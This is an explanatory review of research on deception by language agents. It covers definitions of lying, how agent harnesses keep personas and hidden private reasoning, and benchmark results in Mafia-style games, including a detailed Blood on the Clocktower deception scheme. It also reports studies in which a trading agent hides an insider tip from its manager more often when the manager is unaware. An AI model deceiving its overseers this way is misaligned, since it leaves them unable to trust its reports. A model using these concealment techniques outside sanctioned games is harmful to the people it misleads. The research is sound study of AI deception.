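# Deception and disinformation by language agents, among themselves and against people

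## What is a language agent, and when does it deceive?

A language agent is a computer program that runs a language model in a loop, with a memory and a set of actions, so that it can pursue a goal over many turns. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it produces one answer and stops. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, describes its surroundings to it, records events, carries out the actions it writes, and calls it again. Researchers have put such agents into games, online forums and small simulated societies such as Generative Agents, a town whose residents all run on a language model. In many of these settings, an agent does better if someone else believes something false.

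### The agent loop

Each turn of the loop begins with an observation. The harness collects what the agent is allowed to know at that moment and turns it into text or images. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the party game Among Us inside Minecraft. At each step, their agents receive a first-person picture, their own position, the players nearby, the chat so far and a few signals such as the current phase of the game.

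Memory comes next. A language model keeps nothing between calls except the text that the harness passes back to it, so someone has to choose that text. Ahn and colleagues tried a rolling window of recent steps, and also a running file of beliefs about each of the other players, which a separate model updates at every step. The agent uses the observation and memory to write private reasoning, which comes before any speech and is hidden from the other players. It may include a long-term plan, a guess about who suspects whom, or a one-line note on the purpose of a move. Finally, the agent acts or sends a message. The harness carries that out and includes the result in the next observation.

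The private step matters because an agent can only keep a secret that exists somewhere in its text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with DONE. When a later question asked which option they had chosen, the answers spread across all ten because the models had never made a choice. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8. An agent that must hide a role for a whole game therefore needs that role in its prompt. A scheme it devises during the game survives only if the harness keeps the passage that contains it, or if the agent can work it out again.

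When several agents share an environment, the harness runs one loop for each and controls what each one sees. An agent's messages become part of the others' observations, but its private reasoning does not. Mechanically, deception requires only this gap. How well an agent exploits it depends on the harness as well as the model. When Ahn and colleagues removed the map from their game and gave the killers only a first-person view, the killers failed to kill anyone in ten games.

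### The rules of Mafia

Most experiments on deception among agents use hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, in which a secret minority must deceive the majority. All of them are modelled on Mafia. In Mafia, the organiser secretly deals each player a role. A few players are mafia and know one another; the rest are townspeople, who know only their own role. At night the mafia agree on a townsperson to eliminate. By day the survivors learn who was eliminated, argue about who is responsible and vote one player out. The town wins once it has voted out all the mafia, and the mafia win once at least as many mafia as townspeople remain. Many versions add special roles, such as a detective who learns one player's allegiance each night. Werewolf is the same game with wolves and villagers. In Avalon the minority sabotages missions instead of killing, and in Among Us it kills crew members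 while they do chores. In *Hoodwinked*, a text game that O'Gara (2023) wrote for language models, a single killer shares a locked house with the victims.

These games appeal to researchers for practical reasons. The experimenter assigns the roles, so researchers know what is true and what each agent had in its prompt. The rules permit and reward lying, so agents lie often. Researchers can measure success by counting votes, survivals and wins.

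### One exchange and its vocabulary

Suppose seven agents play under the names Ada, Boris, Clara, Dmitri, Elena, Farid and Greta. Ada and Boris are mafia. The players talk for a day, and that night Ada and Boris eliminate Farid. In the morning Clara asks Ada which side it is on. Ada writes in its private reasoning that Clara is dangerous and that the others should look at Dmitri, but tells Clara that it is a townsperson. Clara asks about Boris, and Ada replies that Boris has spoken very little and that it is hard to read anyone so early. Ada then mentions that Dmitri quarrelled with Farid the day before, which is true. Elena concludes that Dmitri must be mafia and says so. Boris knows this is false but repeats Elena's sentence word for word. The group votes Dmitri out.

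Ada's first answer is a lie, meaning a statement that contradicts the speaker's own information and is made to be believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner sends his captors to look for his comrade in a cemetery, thinking the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. The lie need not succeed either, so Ada has lied to Clara even if Clara never believes her.

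Deception means causing or maintaining a false belief in someone else because it serves the deceiver's goal. The attempt has to succeed to count as deception, so Ada deceived Elena but only tried to deceive Clara. Deception doesn't require words. In Among Us, a killer who stands at a workstation and pretends to do chores can deceive anyone who walks past.

The remark about Boris is equivocation: misleading by vagueness, omission or evasion, without a false statement. Ada could defend every word, but the remark conceals that Ada knows exactly what Boris is. The remark about the quarrel is also equivocation, because it misleads by omission. Philosophers call a true statement a palter when someone uses it to suggest a false one.

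Elena's announcement is misinformation, false content spread without meaning to mislead. The same sentence from Boris is disinformation, false or misleading content spread on purpose to an audience. A reader with only the public transcript could not tell the two apart.

All the deception in this game is licensed, meaning that the rules permit it. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a licence to deceive from an order to deceive. In the old riddle of the two guardians, one guardian must always lie, so a single clever question defeats him. An agent that is only permitted to lie can tell the truth for as long as that helps it. Some philosophers would deny that a licensed falsehood is a lie. Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths. Thomas Carson argues that two hardened negotiators who expect false figures from each other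 are not lying, because neither vouches for what they say. On the definition above, a bluff meant to be believed is still a lie, though the rules of the game excuse it.

### Does deception need intent?

These definitions depend on words such as "information", "goal" and "because", which are fairly easy to apply when the speaker is a person. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs that it could contradict or goals that a falsehood could serve.

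Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, set that question aside. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and they ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human being. An observer can apply this test to Ada without access to Ada's workings, but needs many games to check whether Ada's talk gives the other players false beliefs more often than they would otherwise have them, and whether those beliefs help Ada to win. Some critics object that a model only plays roles. Park and colleagues reply that it can then adopt a deceptive role, sometimes unexpectedly, and that this can do harm whatever the right theory of its mind.

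*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this approach. A sender emits a signal *Y*, and a receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if *A* brings the sender an actual or potential gain, *A* is a rational response to *X*, and *X* differs from what the sender believes. The definition avoids attributing intention to the sender, as Chen and colleagues claim, but the last condition still requires attributing a belief to it.

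*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) counts behaviour as strategic deception only when the agent acts because of what its victim will come to believe, as a poker player does when bluffing. A pattern of misled victims isn't enough to show this, because it can have other causes. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to the garden before, without any notion of what its owner thinks. To separate habit from strategy, Smith and colleagues would change what the victim believes and watch whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit.

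Shkolnikov makes a similar point with a machine that flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit, although nothing in the machine connects its silence to the trade.

Shkolnikov also ran the kind of test that Smith and colleagues call for. Two models played a trading agent that had acted on a secret tip and then had to answer a manager's question about it. The manager already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. With the payoff held neutral, Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen 3.6 27B's was 13 points higher. What a coin or a stick insect does, by contrast, does not depend on what somebody else knows. The effect is fragile, however,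 because it varied with the wording of the question. The gaps were 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded ones.

An agent's deceptive strategy may come from its prompt or its training text. Shkolnikov gave the models a motive to hide the tip, and in another condition also gave them the cover story. Adding the cover story raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen over the motive alone. An agent playing Mafia gets its goal from the prompt, and its training text may well have included the game's usual tricks. Even lies that serve that goal well are therefore little evidence of any objective of its own.

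The stricter test requires evidence that the agent represents the truth and departs from it. Smith and colleagues describe two cases in which this is hard to establish. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding a store of classified documents, and the President questioned it about a security breach. The model assured him that all was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It is hard to say whom it was trying to fool. In the second, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini held to this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model took to be true, in which case its false statement would have been honest.

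A compromise is to require that the model believes its statement is false, but not that it intends to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a response that asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false, given everything before it in the transcript. In the easiest cases, the transcript alone is enough to determine what the model believes. Hidden-role games usually provide such cases because each player's role is written in its prompt.

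*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether it is useful to say that a language model "believes" something. In one of three sets of cases, Smolin and Wilder gave a model transcripts of Werewolf, as a villager would see them, and asked it sixteen questions about whether a given player was the werewolf. For some questions it had to give a probability, and for others it had to vote or bet at stated odds. If the model acts as though it holds a belief, a single number between 0 and 1, inferred from some of its answers, should predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons across the three sets. Weaker models did much worse. So it makes sense to ask what a capable agent takes to be true. But in the Werewolf cases the model answered from the position of a villager, who has no reason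 to hide an opinion, and a werewolf's public answers would be a poor guide to its beliefs.

False speech can also be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is neither error nor ordinary lying. A liar needs a view of what is true in order to avoid saying it, whereas a bullshitter shows an "indifference to how things really are". Frankfurt later accepted that the two overlap, since an advertiser may say whatever sells and also know that it is false. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) explores a test for the difference. If a speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reasons, whether or not they believed it, then the truth is not guiding what they say.

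An experimenter can test this in an agent by giving it the other role. A model might claim to be a townsperson whatever its prompt contains, simply because players in Mafia transcripts usually do. That is indifference in Frankfurt's sense, though Park and colleagues could still call it deception if the other players kept believing the claim and the model kept winning. A skilled liar looks the same in public, because a mafia player should talk like a townsperson. Evidence of the difference has to come from elsewhere, such as votes and private reasoning. If Ada shields Boris in every vote and calls the case against Dmitri a pretext in its private reasoning, it is using the true roles there while denying them in public. An observer who cannot look inside the network is unlikely to find better evidence of a lie.

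The behavioural test is enough for deciding whether an agent is safe to put in front of customers, because a false belief does harm whatever caused it. The test is less useful for predicting what the agent will do under new rules, because an agent that deceives out of habit will then behave differently from one that deceives strategically.

### Three facts about the victim

Findings about one kind of victim, such as a model, may not hold for another, such as a person. Researchers can run thousands of games between agents, but a win may owe as much to the losing model's gullibility as to the winner's skill. Candussio and colleagues therefore built their game around a human judge to test whether a person can detect an agent's deception, while most social-deduction studies pit models against models.

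Whether there is one victim or a group also matters, because a person alone with an agent has nobody else to check with. Members of a group can pool what they know, and Clara can try to talk Elena out of a mistake. But they can also help the deceiver in good faith, as Elena did.

The remaining question is whether the target was warned. A warned target knows that the other party may be lying, as every player in a game of Mafia does, while an unwarned target has no reason to expect deception. The argument about bluffs has some force here. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a lie is a breach of faith, which presupposes a listener with good reason to trust the speaker. Mafia players have little such reason, but a person who answers a friendly message from a stranger may have plenty.

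These conditions can occur in any combination. When agents play Mafia, the victims are a group of models that have been warned. An influence operation, which is an organised campaign that uses false identities to shift an audience's opinion, targets a group of people who have not been warned. Many frauds target one person who suspects nothing, a situation that no game of Mafia reproduces.

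## How does an agent keep up a persona and hide its aim?

An agent that deceives someone over several days has to keep playing the same character, remember what that character has claimed, and keep its real goal out of its messages. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to supply the character's name, history, manner and declared aims each time, along with what has happened to the character so far.

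### Memory in a simulated town

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game The Sims, with 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and considers his neighbour Sam Moore kind. The harness split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as a memory in a list called the memory stream. It then added whatever the agent did or noticed to that list as a time-stamped sentence.

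The stream soon outgrows what a model can take in at once, so the harness scores the memories before each decision and passes on only the best. The score has three parts:

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8.
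- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The model turns both texts into vectors, and the harness takes the cosine of the angle between them.

The harness then rescales each part so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the parts with equal weight:

score = recency + importance + relevance

An agent needs more than raw memories to have a character, so Park and colleagues added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events totalled more than 150, about two or three times a day, the harness showed the model its 100 latest memories and asked for three questions it could answer from them. The harness then retrieved memories relevant to each question, asked the model to draw general conclusions, and stored these with the other memories. In one example, an agent called Klaus was asked to pick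 an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflection, Klaus chose a dormitory neighbour he only met in passing, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Planning keeps the character consistent over a day. When the model was asked moment by moment what Klaus would do, it had him eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one. The harness therefore had the model outline the day in five to eight parts, then divide these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The harness also stored the plans in the memory stream.

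After two days of game time, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers for believability. The full design scored 29.9 on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo in chess. It scored 26.9 without reflection and 21.2 without access to the memory stream. Crowd workers who had watched a replay of an agent's life and answered in its voice scored 23.0, but they were not professional writers, so the full design beat only a modest human standard.

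### A retrieval with a lie in it

Smallville's residents had no secrets to protect, but the formula applies equally to an agent that does. Suppose Ada, from the Mafia game above, lives in such a town. On Monday evening Ada met Boris at the café to plot against Dmitri, and on Tuesday it told Clara that it had spent the evening at the library. On Wednesday evening Dmitri asks Ada where it was on Monday. The stream holds four memories, with invented numbers:

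| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled parts, in that order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitri quarrelled with Elena | 1 | 6 | 0.49 | 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.37 | 2.08 |
| Ada met Boris at the café on Monday | 48 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ada told Clara it was at the library on Monday | 32 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.31 + 0.29 + 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Ada ate breakfast | 12 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 0.74 |

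If the prompt has room for only two memories, it will include what Ada must hide but not what Ada told Clara. Ada will probably invent a second alibi, and Clara and Dmitri could catch the lie by comparing what they heard. An importance rating of 8 would have put the library story first. But the Smallville prompt had the model rate how poignant an event was, on a scale from brushing teeth to a break-up, and a dull alibi would score low. A harness for a deceiver would need to rate memories by how much forgetting them would harm the deception.

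Real prompts hold far more than two memories, but Smallville's agents still lost half of a story this way. One agent, Tom, remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's party, but was unsure whether there was a party. Agents also embellished. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. An honest agent with a faulty memory can contradict itself too, so contradictions are poor evidence of lying.

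### The private channel

In a hidden-role game, the harness can protect the central secret, each player's role, by restating it at every turn in that player's own prompt. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes the result in a nine-player version of Werewolf, where a werewolf, a villager and a seer (a special role) may hear the same talk but have different evidence and different reasons to speak. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a set of 22 social games, labels every message as public, visible to one team or private to one agent.

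An agent that hides its aim must also keep its private reasoning out of its public messages. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, including a six-player version of Mafia. Some mafia agents exposed their partners, and some players with special roles disclosed their abilities, because their reasoning appeared in their public messages. Several teams fixed this without retraining by having their agents write a private block and a public one. The harness forwarded only the public block.

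Such a filter cannot help if the model puts the secret in the public block. In the game Chameleon, everyone but one player knows a secret word, and each player gives a clue meant to show that they know the word without revealing it to the outsider. Half of the ten models that He and colleagues tested gave away their side's secret in Chameleon and in Spyfall, where the secret is a location. The stronger models kept the word out of their clues but often said it in the discussion afterwards. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. Across the ten, success at keeping the secret correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with a test of tracking who knows what in a conversation, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that models leak secrets because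 they lose track of what the others know, though ten models are a small sample for a correlation.

A secret that the agent makes up during play is harder to keep. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proved that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot both keep such a secret and reliably answer questions about it. Shkolnikov's models, which never made the secret choice they had claimed to make, are an instance of this limit. Suppose such an agent hosts a game of hangman, and the board shows a blank, A, a blank, E, which fits both CAKE and GAME. If the player guesses K, the agent must answer yes for CAKE and no for GAME. But its input is the same in both cases, so its probability of answering yes is also the same, and it cannot be reliably right in both, even by answering at random. The agent could write the word into the conversation, but then it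 would no longer be a secret.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this by stopping games after four turns and copying the conversation. In one copy they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. An agent passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed. Without added memory, four open models passed in 2 to 12% of hangman games. Adding one of four existing memory systems didn't really improve the results (0 to 14%), because such systems store and search what the conversation already contains. When the harness kept a short private note and had the model rewrite it every turn, the same models passed in 76 to 100% of games. The notes were usually under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

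In a second task, the agent played a patient with a hidden illness. Some models did poorly even with a private note. Qwen3 32B passed 18% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-OSS 120B. Without the note, Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the diagnosis.

More memory does not always help an agent. When one *MINDGAMES* team added a layer for memory and deduction to its Mafia agent, the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The same design reached 45% after the team trained the model on a stronger model's play. Agents also lost track of public facts. Errors occurred in half of the Mafia games in the competition's final stage, and 45 of these errors were attempts to protect a player who was already out.

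### Slipping out of character

Models also drift away from an assigned persona as a conversation lengthens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggested that the persona, which comes at the start of the text, has less influence as more text follows it. Their experiment used LLaMA 2 70B in conversation with itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). That paper also mentions a finding relevant to Mafia, that instructions to debate made the personas in a group less stable. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the agent the same questions about its persona before and during a dialogue, then subtracting the cosine similarity of the two answers from 1.

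But gradual fading cannot be the whole explanation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real programming session of 1,242 user turns, copied it at twelve points and asked models unrelated questions at those points, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that would normally disclaim any preference might name Python. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, compared with the same models after meaningless filler of equal length. The drift was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily. One short reminder reversed it in nearly all the models tested, although results from control reminders suggest that almost any such interruption may help. These models drifted from their default manner, and an assigned persona may not drift in the same way.

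How closely a model keeps to its persona also depends on the topic. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their default persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI.

Where the persona appears in the prompt also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that lost their system prompt, the instructions that rank above the conversation, when a session resumed. The conversation still contained the persona, but the agents could represent it without speaking as it. Smallville's harness guarded against this by adding a fresh summary of the character to its prompts for plans, reactions and dialogue.

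### Do agents act on the views they profess?

Sounding like a character is easier than behaving as that character would. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) compares what agents reported about themselves with what they did in conversation. Each agent received an age, a gender, a home region and an education, and in some conditions a leaning on one of nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. Each agent first rated a statement on the topic from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others sway it. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another model scored their agreement from 1 to 5. If the survey answers reflected a stable character, they should predict how much the pairs agreed.

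With Gemma 3 12B, agents' ratings broadly predicted how much they would agree. Agreement averaged 3.76 between agents with the same rating and 1.90 between those at opposite ends of the scale. But finer predictions failed. An instruction to take a firm stand should have driven opponents apart, but it raised their agreement by 0.20. Among opponents, the pairs that had claimed to be hardest to sway agreed the most. Mooney and colleagues ran six such tests on nine models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Five models passed the basic test of preference and seven passed the basic test of openness, but no more than one passed any of the four finer tests.

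Some of these failures look like measurement errors. Pairs that shared a liking scored 4.8 for agreement, while pairs that shared a dislike scored only 2.6, and Mooney and colleagues count this gap as incoherence. But in one of their sample conversations, two agents both say that autumn is better than spring, and the judge gives them 2 out of 5 at every turn. The judge seems to have scored whether the agents agreed with a statement that favoured spring, not whether they agreed with each other. The openness score is also doubtful, because it counts yes answers even though a yes indicates firmness on two of the nine questions.

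In other cases, agents do depart from their personas. One agent gave beaches the top rating over mountains in the survey, then told a mountain lover that mountains were more its thing. It had answered yes to all nine questions, including the one about standing firm. Isabella, an agent in Smallville, was also easily swayed. She rarely refused other agents' ideas for her party, and later said she was interested in literature, an interest that had come from them. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains models to be helpful and polite. This training may also hinder deception, since several *MINDGAMES* teams found their models reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia.

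### The prisoner and the guard

An assigned role can still change what an agent does. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) modelled their set-up on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended it. Two agents received the same description of a prison and rules of conversation. Each also received private instructions with its role, its goal and sometimes a personality. The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or an escape, and the guard wanted order. The researchers collected 2,000 conversations from five open models.

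Campedelli and colleagues found that many agents could not stay in role. Conversations failed when an agent spoke out of turn or the two agents swapped roles. This happened in 90.5% of conversations with Mistral, 72.75% with Mixtral and 1.5% with Command R. The researchers dropped the two worst models and analysed the other three.

With Llama 3, prisoners won yard time in 65% of conversations and escape in 3%. In 91% of the escape conversations, the prisoner never tried to persuade the guard. Across the three models, when prisoners did try, the odds of success were about three times as high with a peaceful prisoner and a respectful guard as with no assigned personalities. An abusive guard cut the odds by more than three quarters.

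As expected, giving the guard an abusive personality also raised the share of toxic messages, by about 25 percentage points. A more informative result is that toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a personality, though the prison setting alone suggests much of this behavior.

Later agents have kept roles for longer. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 agents, including two families and six outsiders, through 30 rounds of shared work. The agents updated their views of one another every round and settled into lasting specialities that nobody had assigned. Those with strong ties kept working with their community after bad rounds, while those with weak ties withdrew.

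Agents can therefore hold a role well enough to act on it, but none of these experiments shows that anyone was fooled. The prisoner had to ask for what it wanted, and the people who judged Smallville's agents could read their entire memories. To detect deception, researchers must measure what the listener believes. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) does this by copying each surviving agent's conversation after every public remark and privately asking the copy who holds which role. The questions don't affect the game, and researchers can check whether the remark moved the listeners' answers away from the truth.

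## How well do agents deceive each other in hidden-role games?

Few researchers question the listeners in this way. Most judge deception in hidden-role games by how often the other players vote for the wrong person and how often the deceivers win. By these measures, language agents have improved greatly since 2023, though their success also depends on the game, the opponents and the rules for talking.

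### Early evidence from Hoodwinked

Hoodwinked tested four models that are now long out of date: GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. O'Gara had them play every combination of killer and victims, with 50 or 100 games for each. After a murder, the survivors spoke one after another and then voted on whom to banish. In 18 of 24 comparisons between two killers facing the same victims, the victims banished the more advanced killer less often. On average, they banished the more advanced killer in 36% of games and the less advanced one in 51%.

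O'Gara concluded that the stronger models probably won by talking better. Their moves as killers do not seem to explain the difference. More advanced killers usually waited longer before the first murder, but they killed in front of a witness about as often as less advanced ones (20% of murders, against 21%) and killed about as many people (1.40 per game, against 1.38). Players who had not seen the murder, and so had only the discussion to go on, were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Among eyewitnesses, the more advanced killer did better in only 55% of comparisons, which is close to chance.

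Discussion could mislead even players who had seen the crime. GPT-3 Curie's eyewitnesses voted to banish the killer 82% of the time without discussion, but only 70% of the time after it. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly. Discussion still helped the group overall, because witnesses could tell the others what they had seen. When GPT-3.5 played every role, players banished the killer in 43% of games with discussion, compared with 32% without it.

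The more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of the 24 comparisons, but that count makes progress look steadier than it was. Sixteen of the 18 come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each beating both GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, against every kind of victim. The other eight comparisons set Curie against Ada or GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, and the more advanced model did better in only two of them. Against GPT-3 victims, for example, GPT-3.5 was a better killer than GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows a large jump from the GPT-3 models to the two later ones, but no clear trend within either pair.

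### Rating the deceiver and the detective

Win counts are hard to compare when models face different opponents. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, deals with this by giving each player a number and predicting results from the difference. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected chance of winning is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the game, A's rating changes according to how far the result departed from that expectation:

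new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E_A)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much a single game can change a rating. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected win does.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, gave each model two Elo ratings, one for deception and one for detection. In their text version of the game, two impostors hide among five crew members. A model's deception rating rises when it wins as an impostor, by an amount that depends on the crew's average rating. Its detection rating rises when it wins as crew. Every model started at 1500 with a K-factor of 32, so an impostor that beat an equally rated crew in its first game moved to 1516. The agents received the rules but no examples of how to lie.

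In 2,054 games with 18 models, those trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the rest. Smaller models and models without such training detected deception about as well as they did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took this as a sign that progress in frontier models improves deception more than detection. A separate set of 400 games between two open models fits this pattern, since the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as crew.

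However, these ratings count wins, which don't always require deception or detection. Impostors also win if the clock runs out after 50 steps, and the crew can win by finishing its chores without identifying an impostor. That may be one reason the detection ratings differ so little. A later benchmark on the same game by Mirakhor (2026) tests whether agents deceive or win by other means.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) removed those other routes with Mini-Mafia, a four-player game with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each speak twice in random order, then vote secretly on whom to arrest. Since the mafioso and the detective have every reason to vote to arrest each other, the outcome depends on which of them the remaining villager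 believes.

Costa and Vicente propose that the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, follows a simple formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

The left side is the log-odds of a mafia win, which is zero when the chances are even. On the right, *m* is the mafioso model's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective model's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is the villager model's sensitivity to the difference between *m* and *d*. If *m* exceeds *d* by 1, the mafioso wins 50% of the time when *v* is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Costa and Vicente call *v* detection, but it measures how strongly a villager responds to the more convincing speaker, so a higher *v* helps the town only when that speaker is the detective.

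The formula was fitted to 14,000 games among ten models. When some combinations of models were held back and their results predicted from the others, the squared error was 77% lower than from guessing 50% every time. The predictions were least accurate where the mafioso had a large advantage.

The fitted scores did not favour the largest models. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4 villager said it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest the detective. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective, largely because in 99.8% of games it used the first round of discussion to announce what it had learned. As detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games, so a mafioso playing against it had little need to lie well.

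Even a rating for a single role may not carry over to another game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated models separately in each role over 31,472 games of eight-player Werewolf, because an ordinary Elo score mixes a player's skill with its luck in which roles it is dealt. GPT-5 mini, which excelled as the detective in Mini-Mafia, lowered its side's chances in every role, including the seer, Werewolf's equivalent of the detective. Differences in the rules may partly explain this. In Mini-Mafia the detective always holds the decisive fact and has one day to use it, so it should speak at once. A seer may have checked only an innocent player, and announcing its role early makes it a likely target for the wolves that night. The top two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did well on both sides.

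### Conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

The most striking recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Mafia. The Demon leads an evil minority and kills players at night. The good team wins by voting to execute the Demon before the evil team kills them off. Every player has a role with its own power, and players can talk privately. Some rules give honest players false information, so a liar whose story conflicts with another player's can claim to have been misinformed.

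The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, spent about $20,000 on 386 games between language models. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the year's first flagship model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had the highest rating of all, about 430 Elo points above it. The formula turns that gap into a chance of winning:

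E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−430 / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.084) = 0.92

Astra should therefore win about 92% of its games against a model only seven months older, compared with 50% against a model with the same rating.

A single rating cannot show how much of this lead comes from lying well and how much from catching liars. On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have nearly equal ratings of 1747 and 1743. But Kimi wins 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo wins 88% as good and only 58% as evil. The leaderboard's margins of error are about 100 points either way after 26 to 34 matches, so small differences in rating mean little.

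Patel's records of individual games give a better idea of how the evil teams deceive. In one, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, a player called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives a hint about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power works even after death. Alex whispered to its team that Harper should accuse Alex. "I'm expendable," it wrote, "especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good role that learns the role of an executed player.

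Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker later announced, truthfully, that Alex had been the Baron, and concluded that Harper's information was genuine. Harper became the most trusted player, killed the others night by night and won.

The scheme needed only one lie, Harper's claim about its own role. Harper's accusation was true, and the crucial confirmation came from an honest opponent, the Undertaker. The good team mistakenly treated that confirmation as proof of Harper's role. An honest Investigator would name an evil player, but a Demon knows its teammates and can name one just as accurately. The Undertaker's report therefore distinguishes the two only if Demons rarely sacrifice teammates. Alex's whisper shows that the evil team had anticipated both the Undertaker's check and how the others would interpret it.

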